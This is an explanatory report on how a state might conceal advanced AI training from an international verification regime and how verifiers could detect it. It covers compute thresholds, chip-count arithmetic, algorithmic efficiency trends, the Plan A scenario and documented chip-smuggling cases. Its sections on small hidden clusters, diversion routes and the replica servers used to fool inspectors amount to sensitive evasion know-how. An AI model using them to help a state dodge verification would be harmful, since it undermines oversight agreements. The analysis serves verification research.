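# How a state could hide advanced AI development from international monitoring, and how it could be found

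## What a monitoring regime would watch, and what it means to hide from it

International monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) would let states that agree to limit AI development check that the others keep to the limit. No global regime exists. Several research groups have drafted one, mostly because they fear that companies and governments will build systems nobody can control. Every draft has to account for the possibility that a government signs, shuts down its visible work and carries on somewhere else. A hidden project is AI development that a state pursues in breach of an agreement and conceals from the verifier, which is the state, coalition or agency that does the checking. How well a state could hide one depends on what AI development physically consists of.

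### Training, chips and operations

A modern AI model is a set of numbers called weights, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training sets these weights. A computer feeds data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired result, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually start with pre-training on a huge, general collection of data, then adapt the model to particular tasks or behaviour in post-training. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference. Most proposals forbid training above some size but let people keep using existing models, and the same chips in the same building can be used for either training or inference.

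Compute is the computing power that training and inference consume, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion FLOP/s for numbers in a 16-bit format. At that speed, a single chip would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, and a thousand chips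 would need about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips are idle part of the time while data moves between them.

Developers therefore gather chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to each other. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 megawatts around the clock. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, so the chips alone for such a site would cost about $300 million.

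### Why proposals watch the chips

Training also needs data and algorithms, but these are harder to track than chips because they are files, which a person can copy in minutes and carry out of a building in a pocket. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, gives several reasons to monitor chips. The first is that advanced AI requires large amounts of compute, and the amount used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Another is that compute on that scale is detectable because it takes up physical space and resources. A large data centre has signatures (measurable traces such as heat, power draw and cooling equipment) that an algorithm does not.

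Monitoring is also easier because very few firms can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-speed memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition that had the support of those companies' governments could count chips as they left the factory, or stop production altogether.

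The weakness of this approach is that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is what the agreement is really about. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods reduce the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of capability about threefold each year, and that the transformer design behind today's language models reduced it about sevenfold by itself. A FLOP limit therefore becomes looser every year unless the parties keep lowering it or also restrict research. An entirely different way of building AI that needed few chips would defeat a chip-based regime outright.

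### Two proposed regimes

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to stop progress toward artificial superintelligence, which they describe as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training and be limited to 10^23 FLOP, to keep signatories from simply building on their existing models. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. The treaty would also ban research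 that advances toward superintelligence or undermines verification. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus and approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites.

The second proposal allows AI to keep advancing at a controlled pace. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It calls this course "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace all but a percent or two of the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side may audit. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability, pausing in the mid-2030s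 at roughly the level of the best human experts. Developers publish what happens in their research data centres. Each side can also disable the other's newer data centres if the deal collapses, either because the chips stop working without a code from the rival or because the data centres are in third countries.

Neither regime is in force. Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not exist, and Plan A gives itself, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Plan A also says little about what should follow a suspicion. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that it has a great deal of detail on transparency and mutual destruction of compute, but almost none on how the two governments would settle a dispute before resorting to that destruction. A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that transparency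 would improve on the present situation even without it. That may be so, but a verifier who finds something odd in a satellite image would still need to know whom to tell and what they may demand.

### Where the limit lies

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement forbids or monitors AI work. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that only four give a number for the threshold. These are the draft treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre.

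| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring for training runs above | Ban on processing speeds above | Licence or monitoring for processing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
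| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

Converted at the H100's speed, 10^17 FLOP/s is about a hundred chips and 10^20 is about a hundred thousand.

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand because they have different purposes. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A ban at 10^24 would forbid repeating what companies had already done by then, whereas a ban at 10^27 would leave room for runs a hundred times larger. The low limit is easier to break in secret, because a forbidden run needs only a thousandth as many chips for the same number of days. If methods really do improve threefold a year, the high limit would develop the same problem in a little over six years, when a developer could get from 10^24 FLOP what had once taken 10^27.

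### Three tasks for the verifier

Given a threshold, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's work according to where a chip is. New chips must go from the factory to monitored facilities. Chips made before the agreement began must also come under monitoring; owners declare most of them, and the rest have to be found. Chips under monitoring must not do forbidden work. A state can cheat at any of these points. It can divert chips from the buyer, place or use on record. It can keep an undeclared facility, a data centre that it has never reported to the verifier. Or it can run a forbidden computation in a declared facility and disguise it as something else.

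If no new chips escape monitoring, a hidden stock cannot grow, so the search for existing chips has to succeed only once, at the start. That search is still necessary. Scher and colleagues point out that existing chips might be enough to train a dangerous system, even if they later become a small share of the total, and that neither great power would trust the other's declaration.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden capacity to be the first of the three tasks to fail as thresholds drop. A smaller facility looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse it with. They judge the other two tasks technically soluble, since in the worst case the coalition can halt chip production or cut the power to a monitored site. This standard is generous because it assumes that someone is in a position to take those steps, and their analysis leaves out how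 the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Their ranking still seems right, because inspectors who distrust a declared data centre at least know where it is.

### Three kinds of access

What a verifier can learn depends heavily on whose permission it needs. Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods on this basis.

A state can use some monitoring methods on another state without its consent. These are called national technical means, and Wasil and colleagues include satellite and other remote imagery, estimates of energy use, customs records, financial intelligence and insiders who come forward. The line between methods that need consent and those that don't is not sharp, because the monitored state can close its airspace to aircraft and make it dangerous for insiders to talk.

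Other methods work only with consent: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, where inspectors might interview staff and audit code and training records. Racks of chips look much the same whatever they are computing. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

Access through hardware requires rules on how manufacturers design advanced chips. A chip might report its own location, or send an alert when someone uses it for a forbidden purpose. Much of this equipment is unproven. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), judged that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort, but one of the schemes it describes would first require them to build and install special-purpose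 verification devices. Verifiers would also still need to search for chips because, as Scher and colleagues note, an owner whose chips nobody has located can decline to update the chips' built-in software. Against a facility it does not know about, a verifier is left mostly with the unilateral methods, which reveal the least detail.

### The determined state

Wasil and colleagues assume an adversary who is actively trying to hide, and so does Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that they assumed no trust at all between the United States and China and asked what a state-backed covert project could get away with. The hardest case is a government that is rich, patient, in control of its own territory and anxious not to be caught.

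A state has the money to pay well over the market price for chips and to absorb waste that would ruin a company. It also has the patience to begin early. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, a Chinese diversion effort starts a year before the deal, although *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), the project's list of open questions, says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Within its territory, the state can refuse overflights, shape the records that outsiders might consult, and keep employees away from inspectors.

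A government's wish to avoid being caught helps the verifier, because the government has to give something up for every trace it removes, usually size, speed or skilled people. If it did not care about being caught, it would expel the inspectors and train its models without hiding the work, and the other parties would then have to turn to enforcement through sanctions and perhaps sabotage.

A secret project only has to stay hidden until it has produced what the state wanted from it. Wasil and colleagues therefore want warning that is reliable and that comes before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. How long the project must stay hidden depends on the regime. Under Plan A, the open projects keep advancing with far more compute, so a hidden one has to overtake them. Kokotajlo thinks it could not do so within a couple of years, though over decades it might achieve a great deal.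 Under a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, lawful developers stop, so a hidden project could be slow and still come first.

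## Working out how large a hidden project would have to be

How hard a hidden project is to find depends largely on how many chips it needs, which can be estimated from a compute threshold and the length of the training run. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second but achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in training. One chip therefore performs about 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A state could complete that run in about three days with 10,000 chips, or in about a year with 80.

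| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 500 megawatts | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 58 days |

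A state willing to wait a year would need about 80,000 H100s to break a ban at 10^27 FLOP. These would draw 80 megawatts and need their own substation. Breaking a ban at 10^24 FLOP would take only 80 H100s, which fit in ten servers, cost about $2.5 million at 2025 prices, and draw no more power than an ordinary commercial building might. A search that would reliably find the larger project could easily miss the smaller one.

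The draft treaty allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. This limit fits the treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP fairly well, since 16 chips would need five years to do that much computation. It fits the lower thresholds less well, because the same chips would take only 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft would start to require approval, and six months to reach 10^23 FLOP, its cap on further training of existing models.

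These figures are for a single training run that goes to plan and uses a 16-bit number format. Training in an 8-bit format can roughly halve the time on an H100. But developers also use chips for experiments, failed runs and operating the finished model, so a whole project needs considerably more chip time than its final run.

### The argument from relative compute

A training run that breaks the draft treaty's ban may not be dangerous. Training the leading systems of 2024 would have broken it, yet companies openly sold access to them. An analyst therefore also has to work out how large a project must be to produce a dangerous system.

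The AI Futures Project's answer depends on the hidden project's share of the world's compute. Plan A leaves about 1.5 percent of existing chips untraced, by the estimate Astral Codex Ten reports. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million and uses around half of them for AI research and development. The open developers then have about 200 times as much compute for research. Finding better methods takes experiments, which need chips, so the hidden project should fall steadily behind.

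Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times more compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. (An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.) By the same ratio, a hidden project with a two-hundredth of the compute would move about forty times slower, taking four decades to match a year of open progress. This is a long extrapolation from a rough estimate, but it shows why Plan A expresses little concern about a hidden project in its first few years.

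Half a million chips could still finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two months, which would break every proposed ban. The project is small only relative to its lawful competitors, which have 100 million chips, and a halt on AI development would remove those competitors. If governments had also dismantled the chip industry, a hoard of 100,000 chips might be the largest AI research effort in the world. The argument from relative compute therefore supports Plan A much better than a halt.

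It also assumes that the hidden project has to make its own progress, but a spy or a disloyal employee could bring it another developer's weights and algorithms. A project that steals the weights of the best openly developed model skips pre-training and starts level with the developer it stole from. It could then adapt the model with 10^23 FLOP of post-training, which 10,000 H100s can perform in seven hours. It would still fall behind afterwards, because it cannot steal the chips needed to run millions of copies of the model as researchers.

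Algorithms are even easier to obtain under Plan A, because companies must publish their research. The international consortium that runs the deal then decides which methods are too dangerous to use. A hidden project could read about a forbidden method and use it. Plan A accepts that algorithms will spread this way, and gives this as a main reason for letting lawful developers advance by adding chips while the deal holds back algorithmic progress.

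Stolen methods would be less valuable to a small project, because many improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times more efficient at 10^25. A project with a few dozen chips would gain little from such a technique, while one with half a million would gain nearly all of its benefit.

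### How fast the requirement falls

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If this holds, the number of chips that a verifier must be able to find falls at the same rate. A capability that takes 10,000 H100s running for a month today would take about 120 running for a month after four years. After six years it would take 14, which is fewer than the draft treaty allows anyone to own without monitoring.

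Some results from 2026 suggest that individual developers can move much faster than this. The AI company Magic compared its training recipe with those of leading open-weight models, whose weights are public. It measured loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese system, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. The run cost about $500,000 and used around half the compute used to pre-train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and beat every open base model it could test. It calculates that matching this result with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost more than $100 million.

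Sixteen H100s could perform Magic's first run in about nine months. The draft treaty would require approval for a run of this size but would not ban it. But a hidden project would first have to find or steal the recipe, which Magic says combines tens of changes to the model's architecture, training procedure and data. The comparison also leaves out post-training and the most advanced closed models. Magic cites evidence that newer models from Moonshot and Meta are 2.5 to 3.3 times more efficient than Kimi K2, one of the older models in its comparison, so Magic's lead over the frontier is probably smaller than fiftyfold.

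Over a longer period, much of the improvement has come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year. That is slower than the usual estimate, but the experiment would miss gains that appear only at scale, because its largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in seven hours. All of the recipes and data tested were public, so a hidden project could download them too.

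*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss, or logarithm of perplexity, for 13 OpenAI base models, which are models as they stand after pre-training, trained since GPT-3.5. The evaluation organisation METR fitted a trend to these figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

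The threshold arithmetic should not include that factor of seven, because loss falls with both better methods and more compute, and the trend alone does not separate the two. A forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and a delayed increase in compute took effect together. If so, part of the jump came from a backlog and will not recur, and the part that came from extra chips does not help a project that has few of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also raises doubts about the measurements. He notes that the set of test text is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units during the period, though he doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

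The flat part of the curve may matter more to a verifier than the steep part. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the finished products improved a great deal. Nearly all of that progress came from post-training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. A regime that monitored only large pre-training runs could have missed that progress. This is a good reason for the draft treaty to set a separate, lower cap on further training of old models, but 16 unmonitored chips can reach that cap in six months.

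Pachocki proposes that developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. A limit based on loss would tighten automatically as methods improved, because it would apply to what the training achieved instead of the FLOP used. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply but warned that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A more basic problem with hidden projects is that an inspector can only measure the loss of a model that somebody hands over, so the verifier still has to rely on counting chips for undeclared work.

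### Research that needs few chips

The threefold trend comes from an open industry with thousands of researchers and a growing supply of chips. A halt would stop most of that work, and the requirement would then fall only as fast as secret or tolerated research could lower it. That rate depends on how much compute the research itself needs.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 improvements to pre-training used by the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate how many FLOP the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and its inventors trained each model on a single machine with eight chips of a much older type. One H100 could repeat those experiments in little more than a day. Nine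 of the 36 improvements needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips for short tests.

A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic improvements, and about two-thirds used less hardware than the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

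Several features of the study make small-scale research look easier than it is. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps at scale. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't help large ones. The study also excludes post-training and whatever the leading companies have kept secret. The hardware used for each improvement grew about 2.1-fold a year, which would bring the median to about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continued.

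On the other hand, researchers who are short of chips would use them more carefully, stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for methods that suit small machines. Entrants in a public contest already compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Muon, an optimiser (a method for adjusting a model's weights during training), came out of this contest, and Moonshot later used it for Kimi K2.

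Even the projected 1,000 H100s would draw only about a megawatt. Needing that many chips would hamper a group working within the 16-chip limit, but would hardly affect a state that had hidden tens of thousands. Chip limits therefore can't be relied on to stop the research that makes them obsolete, which is the argument for restricting research directly.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research, but it does not settle what counts as restricted research or how inspectors would verify that it had stopped. It proposes a list of approved techniques for monitored runs above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would examine the code, perhaps automatically, and treat an unlisted method as evidence of forbidden work. This would keep a hidden project from testing its ideas at scale on declared chips, though it could still use its own chips. The draft also proposes placing auditors inside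 companies that used to do AI research. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and suggests that only hundreds of them are critical to progress, which is few enough to keep track of as long as people rather than AI systems do the research.

Patel and Han's results make any such ban harder to enforce. If most of the gain comes from better data, inspectors who look for new model designs will miss most of what they are trying to stop. Collecting and filtering text also looks much like the ordinary work of a search company or a publisher.

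### Whether to limit chips or algorithms

Plan A holds back algorithms but lets the supply of chips grow. Davidson objects that this stores up "dry tinder". By Forethought's reading of the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. At the AI Futures Project's own ratio, in which ten times the compute gives five times the speed, an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year would last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Published but forbidden algorithms add to the danger, since a defector could start using all of them at once.

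After a hundredfold increase, one percent of the world's chips in 2033 would equal everything that existed in 2030, so a verifier would have to catch violations that use a much smaller share of the world's chips. A state would not need a secret building full of diverted hardware if it could misuse a small part of its declared data centres for a week or two unnoticed. Plan A lets each side disable the other's data centres as a safeguard, but Forethought argues that even a few days' delay in detecting a violation might be too long. The violating state could copy out its model weights before losing the chips. The other government might also prefer to join the race, because if it carried out the threat, both countries would lose most of their data centres.

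The strength of the objection depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson grants that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster would do little extra harm. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, a plan that multiplies compute could create the danger it was meant to avert.

His alternative is to stop building chips and raise capabilities slowly through better software. He favours starting there because it is easier to reverse. Governments can restart chip production after a freeze, but they will be very reluctant to tear down vast data centres once they have built them. He also sees two serious drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that reason in internal numbers nobody can read, and software, unlike hardware, is likely to leak to hidden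 projects. Forethought suggests reducing the leakage with better security, algorithms that work only at large scale, and software fitted so closely to the lawful developers' chips that it runs badly on others.

In replies on Forethought's site, one reader objected that software progress is less predictable than chip production, since somebody might find a method that learns from far less data. The reader also thought software progress would be harder to govern, because the US and China would have to agree on which research was acceptable. The reader suggested that good enough compute verification would resolve most of Davidson's worries about Plan A.

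The two sides are partly worried about different kinds of cheating. Suppose a state has hidden 500,000 chips and can get no more. Under Plan A, its share of the world's compute shrinks every year and is negligible once the world's compute has grown ten-thousandfold. Under a chip freeze, its share stays the same while the methods that leak to it keep improving. Plan A therefore protects better against hidden chips. But a state that cheats inside its declared data centres is more dangerous under Plan A, because there are many more chips there and the verifier has less time to react.

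## Tracing chips that are smuggled or diverted across borders

The hidden project in Plan A's scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Chip smuggling into China provides some evidence on whether anyone could secretly gather that many. Smugglers have been moving AI chips into the country since the United States restricted their export in 2022. Prosecutors, journalists and analysts have tried to trace the chips, which makes smuggling the best-measured case of people accumulating compute in secret.

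### What the export controls forbid

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia responded with less capable versions for Chinese customers, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* recounts. Commerce restricted those versions too in late 2023, and Nvidia designed another compliant chip, the H20. Commerce restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, after which China limited imports of it. By the end of 2025 President Trump had agreed to let vetted Chinese customers buy the H200, which is more powerful than the H20.

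Smuggling responds to changes in which chips buyers can get legally. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while H20 sales there were banned. An analyst therefore can't project one year's smuggling onto the next without accounting for those changes.

### The route of a diverted chip

Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies. A smuggler can therefore buy from a middleman, or become one, in a country where the sale is legal. The smuggler names itself or a shell company as the end user, takes delivery, and ships the goods on to China under a false description. A broker there sells them to whoever ordered them.

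Some smuggling methods are crude. Chinese sellers told reporters that they used overseas shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2024, buyers in China typically waited weeks for smuggled chips and paid little more than the American price.

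The last step, selling export-controlled chips inside China, is the easiest to observe because it is legal there and sellers want customers to find them. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, whose sellers claimed a combined stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise servers they only hope to obtain, and several sellers can advertise the same ones.

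### Fake servers in the Supermicro case

The largest scheme to reach a court involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* traces the servers from order to delivery.

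The co-founder and the manager allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 and the defendants allegedly forged records to persuade Supermicro's compliance staff that the servers were staying with Company-1.

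Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, the servers shipped in those few weeks would equal about 29,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, in a day.

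Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025. The servers were already gone, so the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. They later prepared some of the same replicas for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded the contractor and a broker loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the replicas and their boxes. An inspector who only compared the stickers with the sales records could have mistaken an empty case for a real server.

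The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment also accused him of lying to a Commerce officer during the inspection. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the manager has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

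A participant has admitted that the diversion took place. No court has established how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. Prosecutors say most of it did, but they give dates and a value only for the $510 million.

The scheme may also have had help from inside the supply chain. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to cover up server exports to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). If that is right, a verifier using manufacturers' records would sometimes depend on information from people involved in the smuggling.

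### Missing chips in the Megaspeed case

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is much weaker, though the quantities are almost as large. Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia within a few years. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

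A difference of 50,000 chips could mean that the chips were diverted or that they were in warehouses nobody had checked. Nvidia first told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. In December 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found there. Nvidia also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed equipment.

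The sales records are also inconclusive. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had undercounted by 50,000 when it told American officials how many chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed.

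The US government has been looking into the company since 2024. According to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no report of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

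Malaysia is also investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, and Megaspeed has announced an audit of its inventory. In December, news reports cited records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts for Nvidia hardware. The records did not show that any of the hardware reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026).

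Epoch AI counts the 50,000 missing chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents because most seem to be from a newer, faster generation. A state with these chips could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in under nine months. Several governments have investigated for two years with the manufacturer's help, but nobody has publicly shown whether chips on that scale left Malaysia or stayed there.

### Estimating the total

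Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of the whole trade, concludes that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. At the upper bound, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

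Three percent is about twice the share of existing chips that Plan A expects to leave untraced. The 660,000 figure is also more than the scenario's hidden project has, but the smuggled chips went to many separate buyers, and no single project could have used them all.

Every chip smuggled into China has to leave the legal supply chain outside the country and reach a user inside it. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale. Each estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain quantity and records the spread of results.

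The diversion estimate starts from a list of publicly alleged cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for roughly nine-tenths of this compute. The model first reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It assumes that at least half of the Supermicro servers reached China, that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did, and that the reporting is about 80 percent accurate overall.

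The model then increases the figure to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 percent of the smuggled chips. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the total comes from this detection rate, as a rough calculation shows. Taking the middle of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed and applying the 80 percent discount leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If that is 25 percent of the total, the total is about 600,000. If it is 80 percent, the total is about 190,000, and if it is 10 percent, the total is 1.5 million. These figures are close to the model's own results, which have a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

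Epoch AI based that rate on estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud, not on data about chips. It gives the plausible range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. The analogy is untested but has some logic, because a chip smuggler caught once usually leaves records of earlier shipments, whereas a seized parcel of drugs reveals little about earlier parcels.

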